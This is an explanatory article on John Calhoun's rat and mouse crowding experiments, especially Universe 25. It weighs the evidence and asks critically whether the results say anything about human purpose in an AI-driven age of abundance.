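# Calhoun's rodent crowding experiments as evidence about human life in an automated, abundant future

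## The argument from mouse colonies to human abundance

John B. Calhoun (1917–1995) was an American animal behavior researcher who spent most of his career at the US National Institute of Mental Health. Between 1947 and the 1980s he kept colonies of rats and mice in enclosures with plenty of food and limited space, and he reported social breakdown in several of them. Readers in the 1960s and 1970s mostly took his results as a warning about overpopulation. Some writers now take them as a warning about artificial intelligence (AI), arguing that human society might break down as the colonies did if machines come to supply everything people need.

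These writers are referring to Universe 25. In July 1968 Calhoun put four pairs of mice into a walled pen and gave them nesting material and all the food and water they could use. The colony grew to about 2,200 animals. Melchor writes in *Universe 25 Experiment* that as the colony grew, mice turned violent, neglected or attacked their pups, and in the later generations failed to court or mate at all. Births stopped, and the colony died out.

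### The inference in three steps

Written out, the argument from the pen to the human future goes like this.

1. The mice had everything they needed, and their society failed.
2. Humans resemble mice in the relevant way.
3. So abundance from automation endangers human society.

All three steps appear in *Is Silicon Valley Building Universe 25?*, a 2024 essay by the critic Ted Gioia in The Honest Broker. Gioia writes that the mice lived without predators, disease, competition or threats, and that their society still collapsed. He then says that AI is about to displace doctors, teachers, musicians and fast-food workers, and that people will lose their sense of purpose along with their vocations. He extends the mouse result to people by arguing that "if mice need challenges and obstacles in order to flourish", then humans must need them more because they are far more complicated.

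The comparison between mice and humans is weaker than it sounds. A more complicated animal might suffer more from having nothing to do, but it might also be better at finding something to do, and nothing Calhoun observed shows which is more likely. The bigger problem is the assumption that mice need challenges. Calhoun observed that the colony failed even though food was ample, and a need for challenges is one of several possible explanations. The argument begins with the fact that plenty and failure occurred together, but its conclusion about human society follows only if plenty caused the failure.

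"Everything they needed" also overstates what the mice had. Melchor points out that space ran short, and Gioia himself mentions the rule that no mouse could leave. After losing a fight, a mouse in Universe 25 could not move elsewhere, as a mouse in a barn can. The pen had plenty of food but limited space and no way out, so two people can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether it was a place of abundance.

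### Why people are asking now

Some of the people building AI expect abundance on a scale that might make Calhoun's mouse experiments relevant. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, predicts that AI and robots could bring "universal high income" and better healthcare for everyone, though the transition and the fair sharing of the gains remain uncertain (Puri, *Elon Musk Says AI Could Make Everyone Rich and Provide Better Healthcare*, October 2026).

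Teslo (2026) argues in *Curing cancer won't redeem AI* that fears about AI are fundamentally fears of losing human agency and purpose, and that even a cure for cancer would not ease them. Higher incomes would not settle those fears either, because being healthy and well fed does not make a person feel less useless. If Teslo is right about the public mood, a colony of healthy-looking, well-fed mice that stopped living as mice normally do is bound to disturb people.

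The condition Musk describes is usually called *post-scarcity*, in which machines supply most goods so cheaply that people don't need to work to live well. In a post-scarcity town, robots would grow the food, build the houses and staff the clinic, and nobody would need a wage to use any of it. In *We Are as Gods*, a book on the coming "age of abundance", Diamandis and Kotler (2026) quote Musk as expecting the cost of goods and services to "trend to zero", which is the purest form of post-scarcity.

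Post-scarcity is a claim about what people must do, and forecasts disagree about what they will do. Musk has asserted that within ten years an AI or robot will be able to do every job, mental or physical, much better than any human. Robertson (2026), in *If Elon Musk is right and AI makes jobs extinct*, starts from that assertion and asks how people would fill their free time. Yet Hilotin (2026), in *Elon Musk*, reports that Musk argued at a White House event in September 2026 that AI would increase the demand for human labor. Both forecasts could come true only if people keep hiring one another for work that machines do better. Kotler and Diamandis, in *Technology Solved Scarcity*, take a middle position. They expect abundance to remove "low-leverage work" and leave people the judgment, taste and direction that machines do not supply.

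The philosopher Nick Bostrom accepts that jobs may disappear but is more cheerful about it. Index.vn's *AI poses existential risk to humanity as technology advances rapidly* reports that he calls the present economy a form of "partial slavery" because people spend much of their waking lives on work they dislike in order to survive. He imagines a "great retirement" into aesthetic, spiritual and creative pursuits, but grants that people would have to find meaning in something other than economic need.

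These disagreements matter for the mouse argument because Gioia's complaint is about lost vocations, and cheap goods do not by themselves end a vocation. A retired teacher who runs a choir has a pension and also a social role, meaning a place in a group that others recognise. To reach Gioia's conclusion, someone has to show that abundance would take away social roles like this one as well as jobs.

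### What happened, why, and whether it could happen to people

Anyone who wants to learn about people from Universe 25 has three questions to answer, and an answer to one of them does not answer the others:

- What happened to the mice?
- Why did it happen?
- Would the same cause act on people?

Calhoun and his staff counted animals, births and deaths, and readers can check a retelling against what they published. But a record of one experiment does not show whether the same thing would happen again. To find out, scientists rely on *replication*, which means repeating a study to see whether the result recurs. For example, a second laboratory could build the same pen, put in eight mice and see whether births stopped.

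The historian of science Edmund Ramsden told Melchor that Calhoun had always had to end his earlier crowding experiments early because he lacked laboratory space, and that Universe 25 was the first he ran to completion. The extinction he reported was therefore the fate of one colony. Its 2,200 mice shared one pen, one set of eight ancestors and one team of keepers, so they amount to a sample of one for judging whether colonies like this die out. Even if half of all such colonies settled down instead of dying out, a single extinction would be unsurprising.

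It is harder to say why the colony collapsed, because several things changed together. A *confound* is a factor that varies along with the supposed cause, so that either could explain the result. If coffee drinkers have more heart disease but also smoke more, smoking is a confound. In Universe 25, dirt presumably increased along with the number of mice, and the later generations were all related because the colony had only eight founders. Melchor notes that Calhoun's peers asked him at the time about unsanitary conditions and the lack of stress-hormone measurements. Calhoun himself called the study "not normal science" and described it as the "observation and reconstruction of a process".

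Abundance alone cannot explain the colony's collapse, because food was plentiful both while the colony was doubling and while it was dying. An explanation has to include something that did change, even if abundance allowed the change, say by letting the population grow until the animals could not avoid each other. Testing whether ease itself caused the collapse would require a second pen with the same walls and the same number of mice, in which the animals had to work for their food. If that colony also collapsed, ease would not be to blame. Some of Calhoun's other experiments already suggest that the trouble was contact between animals. Melchor writes that when Calhoun added rooms, rodents could live at high density without unwanted encounters, and most of the social damage did not occur.

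An *animal model* is an animal that researchers study to learn about another species, usually humans, such as a rat that gets a new blood-pressure drug before any patient does. *Extrapolation* is inferring that a cause at work in one population is also at work in another, as when a doctor concludes from the rats that the drug will lower blood pressure in patients. *External validity* is the degree to which a result holds for other populations, places and times. A sleep study of students at one university has high external validity if its result also holds for night nurses and pensioners.

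Whether humans resemble mice "in the relevant way" can't be judged without knowing what killed the colony. If it was filth and infection, what matters for humans is sanitation. If it was unwanted contact, what matters is walls, doors and privacy, which people are good at providing. If young mice failed because older ones already held every territory, what matters is whether human newcomers can find a social role, which is at least close to Gioia's worry. Each of these is a different extrapolation, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Melchor adds that studies of crowding in people have given inconsistent results, and that behavioral scientists now think people's reactions depend heavily on factors like personal autonomy and social context.

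In *富足之后，迎来崩溃* ("After abundance, collapse"), the Chinese essayist 叫我以实玛利 (2026), whose pen name means "Call me Ishmael", calls Universe 25 the most shocking study he has come across lately. He says he does not know whether its lesson applies to humans, because nobody can run experiments on human society. He is right about whole societies, but researchers can and do study what happens to people who lose their work or receive an income without working.

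### Proof, support and a source of hypotheses

How much the gaps in the record matter depends on how a writer uses the experiment. The most ambitious use is as proof. In *Steven Kotler on We Are As Gods*, Danaylov (2026) introduces an interview with Kotler by warning that abundance without purpose is a new kind of crisis. "The evidence is already in," he writes, and cites Universe 25.

A single colony that failed despite ample food and no predators is enough to refute the claim that populations in those conditions always thrive. It cannot prove that such populations always fail, because one case does not establish a general rule. It also cannot prove anything about humans, because the colony contained only mice.

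A more modest writer might use the colony as support, something that ought to raise one's confidence in a claim without settling it. There is a standard way to say how much. Let $E$ be the collapse of the colony, and take two rival ideas: $H$, that animals with nothing to strive for fall apart, and $K$, that animals packed into a pen they cannot leave fall apart. Then

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(K \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(K)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid K)}$$

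The left side is the probability of $H$ relative to $K$ after learning of the collapse. The first fraction on the right is the same ratio before learning of it. The last fraction compares how probable a collapse would be under $H$ and under $K$, and it is the only term on the right that depends on the mouse results.

Suppose, for illustration, that collapse in such a pen has an 80 percent chance under $H$ and the same chance under $K$. The last fraction is then 1, and the collapse does not favor either hypothesis over the other. Now compare $H$ with the more optimistic idea that well-fed mice cope with anything, and suppose this gives collapse only a 10 percent chance. The fraction becomes 8, which is substantial support for $H$. Universe 25 can therefore be strong evidence against the view that plenty guarantees mice a good life without being any evidence that idleness, rather than crowding,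 caused the collapse. Writers who cite the colony against AI abundance tend to be arguing against the optimistic view, so it is easy to see why the evidence feels strong to them.

The collapse is less direct evidence for a claim about people, because it supports that claim only to the extent that whatever ruins mice would also ruin humans. If the causes in the two species are unrelated, the mice would have been just as likely to die whether the claim about people is true or false, so the fraction for that claim is also 1.

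Besides the mouse experiments, Gioia cites the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, who argued more than a century ago that people can fall into *anomie*, a sense that life has no purpose, when the norms around them loosen, and that anomie drives some of them to suicide. Durkheim's argument is about people, so it has to be judged on human evidence. Gioia then calls the dangers of AI "intuitive and obvious to all unbiased parties"; if so, his case doesn't need the mouse experiments.

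The experiments require the fewest assumptions when used only as a source of hypotheses, which must then be tested independently. For example, a researcher might hypothesise from Universe 25 that young adults stop forming families when older people hold every recognised social position. The researcher could check this in human records without assuming that humans are like mice, and if the records contradicted it, the mouse results would not be a reason to keep it. *The Calhoun Experiment Study by Means of Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) simulates the colony on a computer. An agent-based model simulates many individuals, each following set rules, so a modeler can change one factor at a time, such as the space available, and see whether the simulated population still declines. A decline would show that the chosen rules are enough to produce one, though real mice might have followed different rules.

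Turing Post's *If We Must Act Now on AI* (2026) proposes a "Post-Necessity Institute" that would test, before the economic disruption arrives, how AI abundance can expand people's agency and purpose. Such an institute could take its first questions from Calhoun's rodent experiments or from anywhere else, because it would answer them by studying people.

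## Calhoun's crowded rats, 1947 to 1962

Calhoun came to study crowding through pest control. In 1946 he joined the Rodent Ecology Project at Johns Hopkins University, which sought ways to control Baltimore's rats. *The Ecology and Sociology of the Norway Rat* (1963), his monograph on his first colony, describes this work. Poisoning a city block usually killed 50 to 85 percent of its rats, but within 15 to 44 months the block had about as many as before. The population then stopped growing, even on blocks where open garbage cans held more than the rats could eat and there was spare ground for burrows.

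Calhoun suspected that the way rats treated one another limited their numbers. In an early trial he released strangers into a settled block, about 65 for every 100 residents. Deaths rose in both groups, and the strangers died at roughly three times the residents' rate. He hypothesised that a rat population with ample food and shelter and no predators would still stop growing because of social contact among its members. A real block was a poor place to test this because people killed the trapped rats, let them go or moved the traps, so he built an imitation block.

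### The quarter-acre pen at Towson

The pen stood in a clearing near Calhoun's house in Towson, Maryland, and covered a quarter of an acre, about as much ground as rats could use in a Baltimore block. Its fence ran two feet underground and carried an electric wire. Traps around it caught 49 owls, hawks, skunks, opossums and weasels in 27 months. Calhoun sank 36 wooden nest boxes into the corners. He let the rats dig almost anywhere but provided food and water only in the middle, inside a small enclosure with four three-inch openings. Ten to fifteen rats could eat there at once without crowding.

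Calhoun wrote in his monograph that he started the colony with five wild pairs of rats from an island in Chesapeake Bay. Only one of the five females bred successfully, and more than 200 rats over four generations descended from her, so the colony was closely inbred. Ramsden and Adams (2008), in *Escaping the Laboratory*, a history of the experiments, write instead that he started with five pregnant females.

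Calhoun tried to trap every rat about every six weeks. His last three full rounds gave 133, 140 and 136 rats at least a month old, and in April 1949 he put the number at 119. He later described the colony as having settled at 150 adults. According to Ramsden and Adams, the colony never exceeded 200 rats.

A population of 150 looked strange because it was compared with 5,000. Ramsden and Adams present 5,000 as the number of rats the pen could hold, and point out that each would have had about as much floor as a laboratory cage provides. Calhoun explains the figure differently in *Population Density and Social Pathology*, a 1962 article reprinted in part in 1970. He writes that so few adults died that, at the birth rate he observed, 5,000 adults might have been alive by the end. The figure is a projection from births, and is little evidence of how many rats could have lived there comfortably.

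Most of the missing thousands had died as infants. Calhoun blamed stress from social contact, which he thought disrupted mothers' care of their young. The adults lived on, and the colony's numbers levelled off without collapsing until Calhoun ended the study in 1949. The plateau covers only the last part of a 27-month study, so it does not show what the colony would have done over ten years.

The Towson rats also had plenty of room, with more than 70 square feet each when 150 of them lived on a quarter acre. *Density* is the number of animals per unit of space, while *crowding* is the experience or effect of unwanted contact, which density may or may not produce. The rats had split into twelve or thirteen local colonies of about a dozen each, according to *Bio*, a biography of Calhoun by one of his daughters. Inside Higher Ed's review of Adams and Ramsden's book *Rat City* puts the number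 of colonies at eleven. According to the book, as quoted in the review, the colonies could usually avoid each other but met rivals at the food hopper and the water trough.

Calhoun had planned those meetings. One of his design rules was to put food and water in a single place that rats from every part of the pen could reach. This colony therefore reached its level of 150 with only one place to eat. With a hopper in each corner, rival colonies would have met less often, and more young might have lived.

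### Six populations in four linked pens

Calhoun joined the National Institute of Mental Health in 1954 and later moved his rats indoors, to a barn outside Rockville, Maryland. There he followed six populations of a domesticated albino strain of the Norway rat for 16 months each. Calhoun (1962) reported the results in the *Scientific American* article that made him famous.

Each population lived in a 10-by-14-foot room. Low partitions divided the room into four pens, each with its own food, water and raised artificial burrow, so a rat could live its whole life in one pen. Ramps over the partitions joined pen I to pen II, II to III, and III to IV, but no ramp joined I and IV. The pens formed a square on the floor, but the ramps connected them in a row, so the two end pens had one entrance each and the two middle pens had two.

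This layout alone was enough to crowd the middle pens. Suppose that every rat stayed equally long in each pen it visited and then picked a ramp at random. A rat in an end pen could only move to the middle pen next to it, while a rat in a middle pen could go either way. Over time each middle pen would hold twice as many rats as each end pen, or about 27 against 13 in a population of 80, even if no rat preferred company or fought for space.

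Fighting made the difference larger. A dominant male could hold an end pen by guarding its only ramp, while a middle pen had two. Calhoun found that such a male would let females through and keep most other males out. As a result, one group might have six or seven females and a single male, while another had 20 males and 10 females. Females in the guarded end pens, which Calhoun called "brood pens", built nests and raised young far more successfully than females in the middle pens.

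So rats in the same room, with the same amount of food and the same overall density, lived in very different conditions depending on their pen. Males that lost an end pen could only move to the middle pens, where they added to the crowd around other animals' nests. A fourth ramp, between pens I and IV, would have given every pen two entrances, so none would have been easy to guard. Calhoun did not report trying this, but his results could depend heavily on where he put the ramps.

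Calhoun let each population grow to 80 adults, about twice the number he thought could use the room with only moderate stress. *The Behavioral Sink* (Wiles, 2011) puts the comfortable maximum at 48, which would make 80 about 1.7 times the comfortable number. A population of 48 is also twelve rats in each of four pens, and Calhoun believed twelve was the largest group that could live together harmoniously. Each rat had less than two square feet of floor, so the rooms were some 40 times as dense as the Towson pen.

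### How the behavioral sink formed

In three of the six populations, the rats gathered in one pen to eat, as many as 60 of the 80 at a time, although the other pens had food. Neither the ramps nor the fighting can explain this. Calhoun called this learned habit of crowding together at one feeding place the *behavioral sink*. The three populations without it also had severe problems.

His explanation starts from the food. In this first series of three populations, the rats ate small, hard pellets through the wire mesh of a hopper, which took a long time. From there the habit built up in stages:

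1. Because meals were long, a rat at a hopper often had another rat beside it.
2. This happened most in the middle pens, where more rats lived or passed through.
3. The rats came to associate eating with company, until they would rarely eat alone.
4. A rat that wanted company went to the hopper where it was likeliest to find some, passing a full one on the way.
5. Each new arrival made that hopper more likely to have company, and so more attractive to the next rat.

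A small calculation shows why the length of a meal matters. Suppose $n$ rats use a hopper, and each spends a fraction $p$ of its time there, independently of the others. The chance that a rat arriving to eat finds at least one other is

$$1-(1-p)^{\,n-1}$$

If 20 rats each spend a tenth of their time eating, a rat that comes to the hopper has an 86 percent chance of finding at least one other rat there. If they each spend only a fiftieth of their time eating, the chance falls to 32 percent. These fractions are made up, but they show how rats could learn to expect company at nearly every meal when their food is slow to eat, but not when it is quick.

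In the second series Calhoun switched to powdered food in an open hopper, which rats could eat quickly. He also installed fountains that made drinking slow, hoping to produce a sink around water instead. The rats did start drinking together, but no sink formed. Rats usually drink as soon as they wake, so they found company for drinking in the pens where they had slept and had less reason to wander.

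This is better evidence about a cause than a single colony can give, because each series had three populations and the outcome varied with the feeding arrangement. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the food, because the fountains changed too and the starting numbers differed. Hammock (1971), in *Behavioral Changes Due to Overpopulation in Mice*, a master's thesis that reviews Calhoun's study, gives 32 founders for each population in the first series and 56 in the second.

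Calhoun says that rats in the sink still got adequate nutrition, but that it harmed everything else they had to do. Courting, building a nest and nursing a litter each take a series of steps in order, and a rat surrounded by dozens of others kept stopping partway through. Gathering to eat did not change the average density of the room, but it crowded some rats far more than others. With 60 rats in one pen, each had a little over half a square foot of floor, while the 20 left in the other three pens had more than five square feet each.

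In the worst-affected groups, infant mortality reached 96 percent in populations with a sink and 80 percent in those without one. The survival rate was therefore five times as high without a sink, at 20 percent compared with 4 percent. Young in a well-guarded end pen did much better than either group. The sink cannot be the whole explanation for the deaths, since most infants in the worst-affected groups died even where there was no sink.

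### What Calhoun counted and what he described

Calhoun reports that nearly half of the first- and second-generation females in the first series had died by the end of the sixteenth month, compared with a quarter of the females in the second series. Many of these females died from disorders of pregnancy and birth. Only about 15 percent of adult males died in either series.

He describes most of the disturbed behavior without saying how common it was. Some females could not carry a pregnancy to term. More of them gave birth and then failed as mothers: they built poor nests or stopped building them, and when they moved a litter they dropped pups along the way and left them. Groups of males pursued females in heat. Among the males he describes several patterns:

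- Dominant males fought for status. At times one went berserk and attacked females, juveniles and passive males, or bit other rats on the tail, which Calhoun considered very abnormal for a rodent.
- Other males seemed unable to pick out a suitable mate and tried to mount males, juveniles and females that were not in heat.
- A passive group ignored the other rats, even females in heat, and moved about like sleepwalkers. Some males came out to eat and drink only when the rest were asleep.
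- The most active males, which Calhoun called "probers", kept chasing females despite repeated attacks from dominant males, and some of them ate dead pups.

These descriptions come from long and close observation, and there is no good reason to doubt that the behavior occurred. But they don't include how often it occurred, so a reader can't tell whether a room had two probers or twenty, or how many a half-empty room would have had. Hammock points out that sexual behavior between males is common in normal animal populations, and that Calhoun found more of it than he had expected. But Calhoun had no uncrowded control group. He let all six populations grow to the crowded level, so none of them shows how the same strain would have behaved over 16 months at a comfortable number. The end pens are the closest thing to a comparison, but they differed from the middle pens in having a dominant male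 at the ramp as well as fewer rats.

### Why these colonies could not collapse

None of the six populations died out. Each had reached 80 adults by the twelfth month, and from then on Calhoun held the number steady by removing the young that survived to weaning. Enough young survived that the populations would have grown if he had left them in. Calhoun therefore imposed the limit of 80, whereas the rats at Towson had reached 150 on their own.

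According to the summary that *Scientific American* printed with the article, such abnormal behavior "can even lead to the extinction of the population". Ramsden and Adams, describing the indoor rats and mice together, write that the population "plummeted and did not recover". That description fits the mice of Universe 25 but not the rats of 1962.

Calhoun believed that reproductive failures would eventually have killed off the colonies, and he had one observation to support this. At the end of the first series, he spared eight of the healthiest rats, which were young adults and no longer crowded. Over the next six months they had fewer litters than he would normally have expected, and none of their young lived to maturity.

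These rats did not recover once the crowd was gone, as they should have if crowding alone had been suppressing reproduction. Calhoun concluded that growing up in the crowd had damaged them permanently. An infection they still carried or an inherited defect would have produced the same result, and he could have distinguished these explanations by giving their newborn pups to healthy mothers from outside. To find out whether a crowded colony would die out, he also had to stop removing the young.

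## Universe 25: the mouse colony of 1968 to 1973

Calhoun let the young stay in his best-known colony. He put eight mice into a closed pen on July 9, 1968, and some of their descendants were still alive more than four years later. Most information about the colony comes from Calhoun's *Death Squared* (1973), a talk to the Royal Society of Medicine in London that the society printed with the discussion that followed.

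### A pen that removed the usual causes of death

Calhoun designed the pen to remove or reduce five things that kill wild mice: shortages, bad weather, disease, predators and emigration. He counted emigration as a cause of death because a mouse that loses its place at home moves to poorer ground, where something else is likely to kill it.

The pen was a square 2.57 meters on a side, with metal walls 1.37 meters high. Wire-mesh tunnels ran up the lower part of the walls, and each tunnel led to four nest boxes, one above another. The top 43 centimeters were bare metal, which the mice could not climb. Sixteen identical cells lined the walls, each with four tunnels, sixteen nest boxes, a food hopper and four water bottles. Paper strips for nests lay on the floor below. The pen stood indoors, with heating in winter and exhaust fans in summer.

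The 256 boxes could comfortably hold 3,840 mice, at 15 to a box. Calhoun estimated that the food hoppers could serve 9,500 mice and the water bottles 6,144, based on the time a mouse spends eating and drinking. Shelter was therefore the tightest limit, and the colony peaked at a little over half of the 3,840 mice the boxes could hold.

The founders were four pairs of BALB/c mice, an albino laboratory strain, from a breeding colony carefully protected from epidemic diseases. They were 48 days old, and each had lived alone for 21 days after weaning.

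When the population peaked at about 2,200, each mouse had roughly 30 square centimeters of floor, about two-thirds the area of a credit card, though the walls and boxes added usable space. Even then, about a fifth of the nest boxes usually stood empty, because many mice crowded into the others in groups of more than 15. Calhoun concluded that a female could always have found an empty box to raise her young in.

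The empty boxes rule out a simple shortage of shelter, but a mother may still have had nowhere to nurse undisturbed. Four boxes shared a tunnel, so she shared her entrance with whatever mice used the other three, and Calhoun describes mice invading nest sites.

### Four phases

Calhoun divided the colony's history into four phases, which he dated by the number of days since the founders entered the pen.

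| Phase | Days | Calendar dates | Number of mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: settling in | 0–104 | July to October 1968 | 8 |
| B: fast growth | 104–315 | October 1968 to May 1969 | 8 to 620 |
| C: slow growth | 315–560 | May 1969 to January 1970 | 620 to about 2,200 |
| D: decline | from 560 | from January 1970 | about 2,200 to 122 by June 1972 |

The first litters arrived only after 104 days, although a mouse pregnancy takes about three weeks. Calhoun attributed the delay to "considerable social turmoil" among the eight founders. He estimated that the population doubled about every 55 days in Phase B and about every 145 days in Phase C. Growth stopped on day 560.

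For the next 40 days deaths slightly exceeded births. The last pup to survive past weaning was born on day 600, March 1, 1970. Females continued to conceive until about day 920, but none of those young survived.

The columnist Stewart Alsop visited the colony in the summer of 1970 and found about 2,300 mice. In *Dr. Calhoun's Horrible Mousery*, Alsop (1970) reported Calhoun as saying that there had been no live births for six months and no conceptions for almost as long. The claim about births matches the later paper to within a few weeks, but the last conception in that paper was on day 920, which fell in January 1971, five months after Alsop's column appeared. Calhoun may have found a few more pregnancies after the visit.

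### The stated doubling time

The 55-day figure does not match the counts. If a population grows from $N_1$ to $N_2$ in $t$ days at a steady rate, its doubling time is

$$T = \frac{t \,\ln 2}{\ln (N_2/N_1)}$$

The colony grew from 8 mice on day 104 to 620 on day 315. That is a little over six doublings in 211 days, or a doubling time of about 34 days. With a doubling time of 55 days, the colony would have reached only about 114 mice by day 315.

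Gwizdałła and Duś, in *The Calhoun Experiment Study by Means of Agent-Based Modeling*, calculate a doubling time of about 33 days from the same figures. They point out that the growth line in Calhoun's graph starts from eight mice on day 0, although no mice were born in the first 104 days. Counting from day 0 gives 50 days, which is close to Calhoun's figure and may be how he got it.

A burst of births could also explain the 55-day doubling time, but it conflicts with Calhoun's own rounded series. Working backward from 620 mice at that rate gives 43 mice on day 104. Four litters of about nine pups, born around the same time, would have taken the colony from 8 to 43 almost at once, and it could then have doubled every 55 days for the rest of the phase. Calhoun's series, however, starts at 20 mice and runs through 40, 80, 160 and 320 to 620. Those nearly five doublings would take about 270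 days at his rate, but the phase lasted only 211.

The discrepancy affects estimates of how sharply growth slowed. If the doubling time rose from 55 days to 145, growth became about 2.6 times slower; if it rose from 34 days, growth became more than four times slower. The Phase C figure fits the population counts better, since growth from 620 to 2,200 in 245 days implies a doubling every 134 days. The discrepancy also matters to anyone who needs a birth rate, such as a modeler simulating the colony. It doesn't affect the peak, the last surviving birth or the decline.

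Even the corrected rate comes from a single colony. When Gwizdałła and Duś simulated Phase B thousands of times, only a few dozen runs ended within 20 mice of Calhoun's totals for both adults and the whole colony. The population typically varied by several tens of percent between runs with identical settings. These simulations are not evidence of how much real colonies vary, but with only eight founders, one late or lost litter could shift the whole growth curve by weeks.

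### What Calhoun recorded of the end

On June 22, 1972, 122 mice were left, 22 males and 100 females. Calhoun projected from the decline of the previous few months that the last male would be dead on May 23, 1973, day 1,780. *Death Squared* appeared before that date, so it predicts the extinction but doesn't report it.

Gwizdałła and Duś cite a later count, a final recorded population of 23 females and 4 males, none younger than 987 days. The last surviving pup was born on March 1, 1970, so this count dates from around November 1972. A film from the same autumn shows survivors gathered around a single feeder. In an essay on the film for the National Library of Medicine, Adams and Ramsden put the number of survivors at about 120, which is closer to the June count.

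Sprouts' *Behavioral Sink* treats Calhoun's projected May date as an observation, stating that the last mouse died on May 23, 1973. But Calhoun projected the death of the last *male*, and females outnumbered males by almost six to one in the later count, so the last mouse to die was probably female. Atlas Obscura's *The Doomed Mouse Utopia That Inspired the Rats of NIMH* is more careful, calling the exact date unclear and suggesting some time in 1973.

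Calhoun later described the extinction as complete, writing in *From Mice to Men* (1973) that all the mice eventually died of old age and the population never recovered. He gave this lecture in Philadelphia on April 4, 1973, seven weeks before his projected date, and it was printed in October. The mice may have died sooner than he expected, he may have revised the text before printing, or he may have described an outcome he considered certain as if it had already happened.

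The colony almost certainly died out, although the date is not documented. Calhoun estimated that its females reached menopause at about 560 days. The last-born females would have passed that age in September 1971, leaving the colony almost no chance of recovering. By May 1973, any survivor would have been at least 1,179 days old. In the survival study that Gwizdałła and Duś used, which covered a related hybrid strain, the longest-lived females reached about 1,050 days and the longest-lived males a little over 900.

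The shape of the decline is less reliable. Gwizdałła and Duś leave out everything after day 800 because people then intervened in the colony, for example by removing some mice. The fall from 2,200 to 122 therefore includes animals that left the pen alive, so it is not a natural death rate. The removals cannot explain why breeding failed, because the last pup to survive was born 200 days before them.

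### From fourteen groups to a crowd on the floor

The colony was orderly while it was growing fast. By day 315 it had 150 adults in fourteen breeding groups. In each group of adults and their young, a male defended a stretch of floor in front of the females' nest boxes.

Over 252 days the most productive group had 111 young, while the group on the opposite side of the pen had 13. Calhoun found the most dominant male in the most productive group, and he used the number of births to measure a group's status. People at the London meeting reasonably asked whether something outside the pen might have made one side better than the other, and whether the dye used to mark the mice had affected them. With only one pen, kept in one position, Calhoun could not separate the effect of a dominant male from the effect of a better location within the pen.

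The 150 adults lived alongside 470 younger mice that had been well cared for. Calhoun describes the sequence in which the social order broke down as the younger mice matured in Phase C.

Young males challenged the established ones for a place, and most of them lost. Unable to leave, they gathered in a mass near the middle of the floor and stopped approaching the territorial males, which in turn stopped attacking them. The withdrawn males still got hurt because they attacked one another. When two or more came back from eating or drinking, their return often provoked a resting male into biting a neighbor, which no longer tried to run. The victim might later become an attacker. Alsop saw one mouse gnawing another's hindquarters while the other sat still.

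The territorial males grew exhausted from driving off so many challengers, and they defended less often and over a smaller area. Nursing females then had to fight off intruders, and they also began to attack their own young, wounding pups and driving them out several days before normal weaning. Fewer females conceived, and more of those that did reabsorbed their fetuses. Mothers moving litters between sites left some pups behind.

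Calhoun's surveys may have added to these losses. He reports that mothers abandoned their young after his staff disturbed the nests, and he treated this as a sensitive sign that maternal behavior was breaking down. That interpretation holds only if mothers at low density usually tolerate a survey. *Death Squared* does not estimate how many of the recorded deaths the surveys caused.

The colony also developed a behavioral sink, as some of the rat populations had. A photograph from February 1970 shows mice packed onto some hoppers and almost none on others. There was food for 9,500 mice, but they largely stayed crowded together because they preferred to eat where others were already eating.

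### The beautiful ones

Many of the males born late in the colony's growth never courted or fought. They ate, drank, slept and groomed, and because nothing bit them, their coats stayed in excellent condition, unlike those of the scarred males on the floor. Calhoun and his staff called them the "beautiful ones". Females of the same age mostly failed to reproduce. Calhoun writes that most of the last half of the mice born in the pen were fully or largely like these males and females, but he gives no count.

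The floor males and the beautiful ones were both withdrawn. The floor males had grown up with good care, competed for a place and lost, whereas the beautiful ones had never competed. Adams and Ramsden quote Calhoun explaining in the 1972 film that the beautiful ones "never learned to be aggressive" and never learned to court.

Alsop gave a different account, in which the beautiful ones were the mouse "bourgeoisie", the families with the best nest boxes, and the scruffy animals on the floor had found no box. If he was right, comfort and high status came before passivity, which is roughly what people who blame abundance would expect. *Death Squared* instead traces the condition to a bad start in life. Calhoun's paper is the better authority, since Alsop was retelling one afternoon's conversation and his description of mice that could not find a box is hard to reconcile with the 50 that were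 empty.

The beautiful ones may also have been physically calm. Calhoun told Alsop that enzyme tests had shown them to be "completely unstressed". *Rats Given 'Culture' As Defense Against Overcrowding* (1978), an article in the US health agency newsletter *ADAMHA News*, also reports that the last generation in such colonies showed no physiological signs of stress. *Population density and social pathology in mice* (Ng, Marsden and colleagues, 1973) compared males from opposite behavioral extremes of a crowded colony and found that the two groups processed catecholamines, a family of chemical messengers that includes adrenaline, differently. This difference could have caused their behavior, or it could have resulted from it, since a mouse that never fights has fewer occasions to release adrenaline.

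### Too many young adults for too few places

Calhoun's explanation was that more mice survived to adulthood than there were social roles for them to fill. In the wild, slightly more young reach adulthood than the group needs to replace its dead, and the surplus leaves. In the pen, far more survived and none could leave. They grew up able to hold a territory or raise a litter, but older mice already filled those roles. He argued that competition for the roles was so intense that it broke up the social groups in which they had existed.

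Young mice far outnumbered the places that opened up among the adults. If the colony had 150 places, one for each adult on day 315, and each adult kept its place for 600 days, one place would open every four days, or about 61 in the whole of Phase C. Six hundred days is a modest estimate, since many mice lived to 800 days. When Phase C began, 470 young mice were already waiting, and hundreds more would follow.

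A shortage of places explains the fighting and the withdrawal, but not why breeding stopped for good. Calhoun attributed that to how the next generation grew up. Mothers drove their young out early, before they had formed bonds with any adult. When these young mice tried to interact with others, a third mouse often walked between them and ended the encounter. Calhoun also argued that animals in too large a group keep their contacts short and weak, which fragments their behavior. These mice never developed courtship, mothering or territorial defense, the most complex things a mouse does. When the older, more competent mice grew too old to breed, no others could replace them.

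This account is coherent and fits the order in which things went wrong. Its weakness is that Calhoun did not measure the number of roles separately from the behavior he wanted to explain. He inferred that the roles were full because he saw young males lose and withdraw. He could have tested this by removing some territorial males every few weeks. If young males had then taken the vacant roles and bred, that would have been good evidence that they had lacked roles.

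The account relies on density as much as on roles. Crowding would make mice walk between one another and groups grow too large even if every animal had a role. When the London audience asked whether overcrowding alone was to blame, Calhoun compared the pen with cities as dense as Hong Kong and argued that high density did not fully explain the abnormal behavior. He did not say how much each factor explained.

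Trouble also did not begin at a fixed level of crowding. ADAMHA News reports that Calhoun's mice typically stopped reproducing at four times their normal density. Calhoun considered about 150 adults the best number for Universe 25, and growth slowed very close to four times that, or 600. But the colony kept breeding until it held nearly fifteen times the number he considered best. Either the fourfold figure describes when growth slowed rather than when breeding stopped, or "normal" meant something else in other pens.

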